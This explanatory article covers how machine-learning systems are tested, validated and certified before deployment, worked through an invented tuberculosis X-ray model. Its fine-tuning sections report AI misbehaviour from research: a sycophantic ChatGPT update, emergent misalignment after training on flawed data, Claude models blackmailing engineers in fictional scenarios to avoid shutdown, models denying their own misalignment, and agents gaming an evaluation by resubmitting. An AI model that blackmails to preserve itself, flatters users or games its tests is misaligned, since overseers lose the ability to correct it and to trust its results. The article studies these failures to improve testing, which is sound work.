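# Validation and certification of machine-learning systems before deployment: what checks exist and what they can establish

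## What happens between training a model and putting it to use

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its rules from data rather than from a programmer. Developers collect examples, such as X-ray images, each with a doctor's diagnosis. In a process called training, an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the diagnoses. Before the model is put to use, developers usually modify the trained model, test it, and in some fields submit the results to a regulator, an auditor or a certification body.

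To check ordinary aircraft software under DO-178C, the main standard in that field, engineers test the conditions that contribute to each decision in the code. A trained model has no such written conditions to test. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020, mainly with transport in mind, and concluded that no certification method for machine-learning software existed yet. It explained that a specification would now have to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. Regulators and standards bodies have written a good deal since then, but much of the evidence they look at still comes from a simple test, in which somebody runs the finished model on cases with known answers and counts the errors.

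### The steps, and who sees the results

Suppose a company has trained a model to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The World Health Organization has recommended this kind of software for screening since 2021.

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, divide the work into four stages, which are data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. They describe the process as a spiral because developers return to an earlier stage when they get a poor result.

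Our company first adjusts its model. It may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand X-rays from the country where the company hopes to sell it. It may also ask radiologists to judge the model's outputs, then use this feedback to train the model towards the outputs they preferred. The developers choose settings, such as the size of the network, by comparing candidate versions on a separate batch of images called the tuning set. (Tuning here means choosing settings, not further training.) Only the development team sees the results of these comparisons, and it sees them many times.

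Internal tests come next. The company runs the finished model on a test set, which is data it kept out of training and tuning and uses only for this measurement. The test images may come from the same pool as the training images. A harder test, external validation, uses data from places, times or people that supplied none of the development data. Walston, Seki and colleagues (2024), in *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine*, explain that developers need it because a model can learn a shortcut that works only in the original data, and a test on more of the same data will not expose it. At this stage the company still decides whether to publish the results, go back to training or drop the project.

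Outside review takes different forms, and it matters a great deal who runs the tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly reads evidence that the maker has produced. A maker that wants to sell a medical device containing AI sends the agency a file. In its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), FDA asks for a description of the device and its users, an account of the data and the model's development, test results, labelling, and plans for monitoring after release. FDA staff see the file and can ask for more, while the public gets a summary. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finalising it among its top priorities for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

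In 2024 the World Health Organization went further and invited makers of tuberculosis software to submit their products for independent assessment. The Geneva foundation FIND assessed them on an independent platform, and an expert group then decided which ones met the organization's standards. Six did, according to a statement reprinted by the patient group EATG in *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). Other things being equal, an independent assessment is better evidence than a maker's own file, at least if the maker had no access to the test images and so could not tune its model to them.

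Then the company releases the model. A clinic that buys it typically sees the instructions for use, some headline figures and perhaps a certificate, but rarely the versions that failed.

### Five words for checking

*Verification* is checking that a system meets a written specification. If the specification requires the software to accept digital X-rays and reject scanned film, an engineer can verify this by testing it with both. For some properties, a mathematical proof can replace a test.

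*Validation* is gathering evidence that a system does its intended job for its intended users. A product can pass verification and still fail validation. The tuberculosis model, for example, might meet every line of its specification but perform poorly in a district where many people have had the disease before. Chest X-rays are known to raise many false alarms where HIV and past tuberculosis are common (Scott, 2025, *Clinical evaluation of computer aided...*). To validate the model for that district, the company would have to test it on patients like the ones who live there.

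An *audit* is an examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, by people who did not build it. A hospital chain might hire a firm to check the company's records and confirm that no patient appears in both the training set and the test set. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for this work, specifies that the auditor must have the criteria before the audit begins. Under the same standard, an outside consultant who acts on the company's behalf and under its control counts as the company.

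*Conformity assessment* is the legal procedure for showing that a product meets the rules before its maker sells it. For some products, the law lets the maker do this alone. Our company would then compare its own file with the rules and sign a declaration. For other products, the law requires an outside body to carry out the assessment. ISO and IEC use the term more broadly, for any demonstration that something meets stated requirements, including testing and certification.

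*Certification* is a written statement by an outside body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Accreditation is official recognition that a body is competent to certify or test others. Many makers of medical devices hold a certificate under ISO 13485, a standard for quality management. This certificate covers how a company runs its design and production, so it doesn't show how many tuberculosis patients the company's model misses. ISO/IEC point out that a certificate is not by itself a legal guarantee.

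### The two meanings of "validation"

Of these words, "validation" is the most confusing, because two professions use it for different steps. Walston and colleagues trace the machine-learning usage to a 1996 book by the statistician Brian Ripley, in which the "validation set" is the data for choosing settings, such as the number of units in a neural network. In medicine, the word meant testing a finished model without altering it. When Google researchers published a well-known study of eye disease in a medical journal in 2016, they followed medical usage, calling the data for choosing settings the "tuning set" and the data for testing the finished model the "validation set". A team that later reproduced the study called them the "validation set" and the "test set", respectively.

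Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation" in studies*, counted how often this happens. They took 201 papers on medical imaging that used the word for some step in building a model. In 118 papers it meant tuning alone, in 74 it meant testing alone, and in 9 it meant both. The share using the tuning sense was about the same in medical journals (59%) as in other journals (58%). A reader may mistake a score from the tuning stage for a result on fresh cases, when performance on outside data tends to be lower, often by a wide margin. Kim and colleagues did not measure how many readers make this mistake, but 68 of the 201 papers had set aside no separate data for testing, so readers had many opportunities to make it.

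US and EU rules use "validation" differently. FDA tells companies not to use the word for tuning in their submissions and reserves it for evidence about a specific intended use. In the EU's AI Act, at least as it stood before *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it, "validation data" is for tuning and "testing data" is for the independent check before sale (European Commission, *Article 3*). A company that sells the same device in both markets may therefore have to use the word in both senses. From here on, "validation" means evidence that a system does its intended job for its intended users, and "tuning set" means the data used to choose settings.

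### The tuberculosis example in numbers

In this invented example, the company now tests its model on 2,000 people, 200 with tuberculosis and 1,800 without. The model flags 180 of the 200 people with the disease and 180 of the 1,800 without it.

| | Has tuberculosis | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the X-ray | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 1,620 | 1,640 |
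| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

The table gives three measures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags (180 / 200, or 90%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged (1,620 / 1,800, also 90%). Positive predictive value, calculated along the top row instead of down a column, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases (180 / 360, or 50%). It is lower than the other two because healthy people outnumber sick people nine to one in this group. The model wrongly flags only 10% of healthy people, but that is 180 people, as many as the sick people it correctly flags.

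It follows that positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is. If *p* is the share of people tested who are sick,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 10%, this gives the 50% above. Suppose the company uses the same model in a town where 1% of people have tuberculosis, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 2,000 people, the model would flag 18 of the 20 who are sick and 198 of the 1,980 who are healthy, so its positive predictive value would drop to about 8%.

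Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, doesn't show most of this. The invented model's accuracy is 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%. A program that never flagged anyone would also score 90% while missing every patient.

The figures also depend on a threshold that the maker or the clinic sets. Tuberculosis software typically gives each image an abnormality score and flags those that score above the threshold. A lower threshold would generally catch some of the 20 missed patients but cause more false alarms. A 2021 toolkit for health programmes, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted...*, uses "calibration" to mean setting that threshold locally. Here the word has its more usual statistical meaning, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each person in a group a 70% chance of having tuberculosis, about 70% of them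 should turn out to have it.

Testers can compute any of these measures separately for groups such as women or people over 65, which gives the model's subgroup performance. For hiring tools, the common measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

### Five questions about scope

"Sensitivity 90%" sounds like a property of the model, as weight is a property of a brick. It is really a result that one version got on one group of people at one time. The same holds for certificates, and ISO/IEC have a term, the scope of attestation, for the range of things that such a statement covers. Anyone who reads a test report or a certificate can find its scope with five questions:

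1. Which version of the system does it cover?
2. For what use?
3. For which people, in what places and with what equipment?
4. By what measure?
5. As of what date?

The table above answers only the fourth question and part of the third, but a serious reviewer wants answers to the rest. In a draft specification for makers who want its approval for tuberculosis software, WHO (2024) asks for the algorithm's version and release date. If some of the evidence comes from an earlier version, the maker has to list what changed and justify why the old results still count. This requirement matters in practice, because all three products whose evaluations informed WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* for its 2021 recommendation had newer versions in use by 2025.

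WHO limits the specification to software that replaces a human reader in screening or triage. Software that assists a reader is excluded because the specification follows a 2021 recommendation for software used in place of human readers. People who screen positive need a confirmatory test before treatment, since a flag is not a diagnosis. The positive predictive value of 50% in the invented example may therefore be quite acceptable, though it would be alarming if clinics started treatment based on the flag alone.

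The choice of people tested also limits what an evaluation can establish. WHO's recommendation covers people aged 15 and older, and WHO rates the evidence behind it as low-certainty. Its reviewers could not combine the accuracy figures into one estimate, partly because the evaluations used different populations and settings, so they reported ranges. A buyer whose patients differ from the people tested faces distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was tested on and the cases it is used on.

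WHO's specification does not cover clinical utility, and WHO says separate studies are needed to show whether the software improves care in a given population. A product can therefore meet every accuracy requirement before anyone has shown that it improves care.

A certificate can become outdated even when the software stays the same. The FDA warns that the systems that feed a model, such as X-ray machines, can change in ways that affect its performance and that users may not notice. Certifiers allow for this by repeating checks to keep a certificate valid, a process ISO/IEC call surveillance. They can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirements. A buyer with a two-year-old certificate can ask the body that issued it whether it is still valid.

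## Feedback and fine-tuning, and why they call for fresh tests

A model usually changes several times between the end of its training and its first sale, and often again afterwards. Whether the old version's test results still hold depends on how much of the model's behavior each change affects, and developers have often misjudged this.

### Fine-tuning on examples

Suppose the tuberculosis company wants its software to write a short report on each X-ray as well as give a score. The company starts with a language model, a program that predicts text one piece at a time, that also accepts images. It then collects a few thousand X-rays, each with a radiologist's report.

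In supervised fine-tuning, an algorithm gives the model an X-ray and the opening words of the radiologist's report, then computes the probability that the model assigns to the next word in the report. It adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise that probability, then moves on to the following word. Developers often stop after a few passes through all the examples, called epochs, because a model trained on the same examples too many times starts to memorise them. Many use LoRA, a method that leaves the original numbers unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which takes fewer computing resources.

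Training only on good examples teaches the model to imitate them but gives it no information about which mistakes are serious. To convey that some answers are better than others, developers usually train it on comparisons between answers.

### Learning from comparisons

The company has its model write two reports on the same X-ray, and a radiologist picks the better one. After some thousands of these choices, the company fits a second model, the reward model, which gives any report a score *r*. The usual formula goes back to work on rankings by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952:

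P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

If report A scores 1.5 and report B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater would choose A about 73% of the time. An algorithm fits the model by adjusting the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing the sum of the negative logarithms of those choices' predicted probabilities. A rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the sum, and a rater who picks B adds 1.31.

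This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%. A reward model can therefore rank two bad reports correctly without indicating that both are bad.

The company then trains the report-writing model to produce reports with high scores. The reward model is only an approximation of what radiologists want, and if this training goes on unchecked it tends to find text that scores well for poor reasons, such as length. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The training maximises

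average *r* − β × drift,

where drift is a measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(*r*/β). With a large β the model stays close to where it started, and with a small one the reward model takes over.

A model fine-tuned on human feedback reflects the judgement of its raters and of whoever wrote their instructions. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that the instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness when contractors compared answers for training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. Any two contractors disagreed in about a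 quarter of comparisons.

The formula does not represent the reasons behind a disagreement. A figure of 73% could mean that every radiologist wavers between the two reports, or that 73 out of 100 always prefer A and 27, perhaps those who work where HIV is common, always prefer B. The reward model fits both cases equally well, and training then pushes towards A for everybody.

Users can also act as raters. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter people and encourage impulsive decisions. The interpretability company Goodfire notes in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that the update was tested before release and that users' reports revealed the problem. OpenAI later wrote that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

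### A better average and a worse group

An update can also make a system worse for some people while its overall score rises. In an invented example, a company tests the old and new versions of its system on the same 1,000 people. The old version judges 900 of them correctly. The new version corrects 50 of the old errors but makes 30 new ones, so it judges 920 correctly. All 30 new errors are in one group of 100 people, and none of the 50 corrections are in that group.

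| | People | Right before the update | Right after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 100 | 90 (90%) | 60 (60%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 810 (90%) | 860 (96%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 920 (92%) |

Before the update, the company could truthfully report that its software worked equally well for both parts of the population. That is no longer true, but the rise from 90% to 92% doesn't show this. To find the problem, the company has to recompute the group's results for the new version. Comparing the two versions person by person also helps, because it shows that the net gain of 20 consists of 50 corrected errors and 30 new ones, and someone can then check who the 30 people are. The FDA can approve in advance a plan for later changes to a medical device, but the plan has to include the tests that each change must pass.

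### Side effects that researchers have measured

Calibration can get worse without any loss of accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model before and after post-training, a term that covers both fine-tuning and preference learning. The test was part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects. The average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often its answers were correct rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 afterwards.

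The formula for the penalty suggests one way this can happen. Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and A is right in 70% of such cases. The reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 95%. The model's top answer is still A, and it is still right 70% of the time, so a test of accuracy would find no change. But a clinic that used the 95% to decide who needs a second test would badly underestimate the chance of error, which is 30% rather than 5%.

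GPT-4 is an old model, so we can't assume its figures hold for current ones. But getting models to signal uncertainty is still fairly hard. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to fix ten known failures in small open models. One of these failures was answering confidently instead of signalling uncertainty, and the best method for it closed 39% of the gap to a perfect score.

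Fine-tuning a model to change its tone can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and had every reply rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They fine-tuned five models, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested each model before and after on questions with checkable answers.

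The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and 8.6 points on medical questions. The increase was larger when the user sounded sad (11.9 points) or stated a false belief (11 points). But scores barely changed on MMLU and on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A company that had rerun only these two benchmarks would probably have released most of the warm models.

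The warmth seems to have caused the loss. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, terse replies, and those versions did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning, produced a similar but smaller and less regular loss. So a change to a product's standing instructions may need a retest too.

Fine-tuning on narrow, bad data can have surprising effects on a model's behavior elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the flawed code was for a security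 class.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI and got the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect. Subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones, so skimming the training data could miss the more harmful errors. The effect also appeared when the team trained a reasoning model without examples, only by rewarding wrong answers.

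Few companies would do any of this on purpose, but bad data can also get in by accident, and the evidence on that more practical worry is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that the outcome depended on the share of incorrect answers in the data. With text that people had written naturally, they saw broad misbehaviour only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning models on web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause broad misbehaviour, but fine-tuning them on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did. Companies often use machine-written examples because they are cheap, and those that do may be more exposed than those that fine-tune on ordinary documents.

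The damage is also uneven, which makes it easy to miss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied from one test question to the next, and that the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would do on that question afterwards. If this holds up, developers could use that activity to decide where to test first.

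Asking a fine-tuned model whether it is aligned is a poor substitute for testing it again. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting versions described themselves as misaligned, but others produced harmful output and still identified themselves as aligned.

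Repair can be easy once somebody has noticed the problem. Wang and colleagues removed the insecure-code model's misbehaviour by training it further on 200 harmless examples. Prevention may have more serious side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers blocked a small part of a model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach. They tried this on a single model, so the result may not hold for others.

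### Repairing behaviour without spoiling the test

When a model fails a test, the obvious remedy is to train it on cases like those in the test. Anthropic tried this after its Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the behaviour mainly to a gap in the training data. The safety examples were nearly all ordinary chats, while in the scenarios the model was acting on its own with software tools.

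In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved 22% of the time in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research or framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the answers used for fine-tuning also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios close to a blackmail test, and the model then almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on scenarios close to the test also brought no improvement in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. The blackmail test had in effect become part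 of the training material, so a good score on it was no longer evidence of how the model would behave in other situations.

The team got better results by training on conversations it wrote, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These differ greatly from the test, in which the AI itself faces the dilemma. But about 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of these conversations brought the same improvement as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better in the broader audit. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

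In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments on a smaller model, the gains from such documents persisted through later training with rewards.

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models with its own tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of 0% on them does not guarantee safety. Seven months later, a colleague at the company was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since the advice conversations were the best of many data sets that Kutasov and colleagues tried, while Lindsey was describing what often happens.

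The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues worked under rules that make this sort of self-deception harder. For each failure, they tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once and never saw the test questions. A further benchmark stayed hidden from them altogether. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

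The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method could not score well by improving on some benchmarks while failing on another. For example, a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, with the lowest figure for agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and the highest for exploiting loopholes in a task. On the hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untreated model on all ten failures. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over. The figures for the best methods are somewhat inflated because each is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

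A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Human developers, who are usually not monitored, do the same thing when they rerun a test until the score looks good.

To catch side effects, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. They acknowledge that a method could still harm abilities they did not measure. The warm models would mostly have passed such a check, and so could an update that raised the number of right answers from 900 to 920 but gave one group worse results.

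### Repairs for unequal errors

One of the ten failures was social bias, meaning that what the model writes about a person depends on their demographic group. The best method closed 60% of the gap, and the improvement carried over to the hidden benchmark and to a model twice the size. Developers have a longer-established set of repairs for models that classify or score people, such as an X-ray reader or a hiring tool.

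*Reweighting* changes how much each training example counts. If a company has 9,000 X-rays from men and 1,000 from women, it can give each woman's image nine times the weight, so that the two groups count equally in total. But it still has only 1,000 images of women, and a model can memorise a small set of heavily weighted examples instead of learning from them.

*Retraining the last layer* takes less computation. Most of a neural network turns an image into a list of features, and its last layer weighs these to reach an answer. Developers freeze everything else and retrain only this layer on a small set in which the groups are balanced. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed that this can work well on photographs of birds where the background had misled the original model. The network had learned what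 the birds looked like, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. The method cannot help a group if the earlier layers never learned to detect the signs of disease in it.

*Separate thresholds* leave the model unchanged but set a different score for each group at which it flags someone. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to choose them so that sensitivity is equal across groups. In an invented example, a threshold of 0.5 catches 90 of 100 sick men but only 80 of 100 sick women. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.4 catches 90 of them too, but false alarms among 900 healthy women rise from 90 to 150. Whether that is fairer depends on how one measures unfairness. A clinic using this method also has to know each patient's group. US employers largely can't use it in hiring, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different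 cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests.

All three repairs use data from particular places, and they may not hold elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this with models for chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans. Such models can detect a patient's age, sex or race from the image and use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The team tried several repairs, including rebalancing the data and training the model to discard demographic information. On data from the original source, the repairs narrowed the gaps between groups with little loss of overall accuracy. On data from other hospitals, the models that had been fairest on the original data were often no longer the fairest.

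A threshold of 0.4 for women suits women's scores at one hospital, which depend on its machines and mix of patients. Another hospital may have older equipment, or more women with advanced disease, and then the same threshold produces a different gap. In an earlier study of skin images and health records, *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues found that several such differences usually occur together, so methods that guarantee fairness under one kind of shift offer little protection.

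If a maker claims to have removed a gap, a hospital therefore needs to check that claim on its own patients. Before that, developers can choose models that are more likely to stay fair in new places. Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal features held the least demographic information tended to stay fairer there than models chosen for having the smallest gap in the original setting.

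## Testing accuracy on data the model has not seen

Testing a developer's model on a hospital's own patients is one step in a longer procedure. The developer first defines the intended use, sets a measure and a pass mark, splits the data, runs the test once, and tests again at outside sites. A hospital or clinic then runs the model silently alongside current practice before putting it to use in stages. The early steps take fairly little effort because they use existing records. The later ones can take months, but they come closer to real use and expose errors that the early steps can't.

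### Fixing the use, the measure and the pass mark

The claim "detects tuberculosis" is too vague to test. The company in the earlier example might instead write that its model selects which adults at a screening camp should give a sputum sample. The test set should then consist of adults at such camps, most of them well, and the correct answer for each person is the laboratory's result on the sputum, not a radiologist's opinion of the X-ray.

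Experts sometimes disagree about the right answer. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has several standard definitions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored one model's predictions against three of them, using 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based group of nine hospitals. One definition gave 5,832 cases and another only 2,366.

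The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. The definition with the highest AUC did not have the highest positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who had sepsis. At comparable thresholds, that share was 6.8% under the definition with an AUC of 0.94 and 11.4% under the one with an AUC of 0.89. A team that chose its definition and measure after seeing the results could therefore make this model look better or worse while reporting only accurate figures.

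AUC is useful for comparing models because it doesn't depend on a threshold. But a clinic has to choose a threshold to use the model, and it can tell little from the AUC about how many false alarms to expect. The company should therefore also set a minimum sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold, and decide before testing how to account for chance.

The invented model caught 180 of 200 sick people, or 90%. Another 200 sick people would probably have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a range of plausible values for the true sensitivity:

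[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share (0.9), *n* is the number of sick people (200), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which is an interval calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of tests. The interval runs from 85.1% to 93.4%. If the pass mark is 88%, the observed 90% is above it but the lower end of the interval is below it, so the company has to say in advance which of the two figures must reach the pass mark.

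| Sick people in the test | Caught | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 69.9% to 97.2% |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 88.6% to 91.2% |

The 1,800 healthy people in the test do not narrow this interval, because sensitivity depends only on the sick. A test set with many people can therefore give an imprecise estimate of how many cases the model misses, and an even less precise one for a single group of patients. The interval also accounts only for chance. If the company tested the wrong people, or the model had already seen data from some of them, the true sensitivity may lie far outside it.

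### Splitting the data

Many patients have several X-rays, so if a company splits the images at random, one patient's January X-ray may go into the training set and the March one into the test set. The model can then score well by recognising an old scar or the shape of the ribs, which won't help it with new patients. The company should instead split the data by patient, so that all of a patient's images go into only one of the training, tuning and test sets.

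Developers should also split the data by date and keep the most recent months for the test. A deployed model always works on cases that arrive after its training, and a random split hides any change over time. Dutta and colleagues trained their copy of the sepsis model on about 250,000 visits from January to May 2023, then tested it on visits from March to August 2024, with no overlap between the two populations.

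Splitting the data incorrectly usually causes leakage, which means the test score is too high because the model received information during development that it would not have in real use, or because of some other flaw in the test set. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) compiles reviews from 17 fields that found leakage or closely related errors, affecting 329 papers in all. Individual reviews found such errors in all 62 radiology papers examined, all 17 in satellite imaging, 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology and 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry. People who write such reviews usually suspect a problem already, so these figures don't show what share of all papers has one. They do suggest that leakage is more than a beginner's mistake in a few careless fields.

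Some of these errors come from a poor separation between training and test data. The developers may have no test set at all, or the same image may be in both sets under different file names. A less obvious error is to use the whole data set to choose the model's inputs and only then split it. The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* describes a simulation with 50 imaginary patients and 5,000 random measurements unrelated to their diagnoses, so no model can do better than a 50% error rate. If one picks the 100 measurements that best match the diagnoses across all 50 patients, and only then holds some patients out for testing, the apparent error rate is about 3%.

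Other errors come from inputs that reveal the answer. A model that predicts high blood pressure will do very well if one of its inputs is a prescription for blood pressure tablets. Epic Systems, a US company that sells health-record software, used antibiotics as an input to the first version of its sepsis model. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert at that point adds little. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this partly explains why the model did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own.

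The test set can also differ from the cases the system will be used on. This happens when the training data come from later dates than the test data, when the same people appear in both, or when the developers leave out difficult cases. If the tuberculosis company discards every X-ray on which two radiologists disagreed, it will measure accuracy only on the easier X-rays.

Signs of leakage can include an implausibly high score, a sharp drop in the score at the first outside site, a collapse in the score when the developers remove a single input, and an elaborate model that beats a simple one by a margin nobody can explain. Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All of those claims failed once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage. They propose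 that authors fill in a sheet arguing, for each type of leakage, why their work is free of it. This takes little effort, but it depends on authors noticing their own mistakes.

A more recent check discards predictions made too late to be useful. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the sepsis model's AUC using only predictions made before staff had acted. Excluding predictions made after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not change the AUC under the definition of sepsis used to train the model. Excluding those made after the first lactic acid test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, cut the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. A second measure of accuracy rose at the same time, so part of the drop may come from a change in the mix of patients. Still, it seems likely that the model predicted sepsis partly from what doctors had already done.

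Language models have their own form of leakage, called contamination, in which test questions turn up in the text they trained on.

### Testing once

The company now freezes the model and its threshold and runs the test. If the score is disappointing, the team may be tempted to adjust the model and test it on the same images again, but that would be using the test set as a tuning set. Anthropic's blackmail test lost its value in a similar way once Anthropic had trained a model on similar scenarios.

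Suppose a company has 20 versions of its model, all with a true sensitivity of 90%, and tests each one on 200 sick people. If the 20 results were independent, the best would be about 94% by chance alone. The inflation is smaller when all the versions are tested on the same 200 people, because they tend to miss the same cases. But a company that publishes only its best result will still, on average, overstate its model's sensitivity.

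An outsider can seldom tell from the published figure whether a company has tuned its model to the test data through repeated testing. A log of every test run would show this, as would a lower score on new patients. It is safer for another organization to hold the test images and run the software, as FIND did for makers of tuberculosis products. If the model fails, the company can retrain it, but then needs to test it on patients it hasn't used before.

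### Outside sites and changed conditions

Testing a model on held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data keeps many conditions the same, including the machines, local record-keeping habits and mix of illnesses. External validation at other hospitals changes all of these at once. Ideally the company uses several outside sites, since a single one may happen to suit the model.

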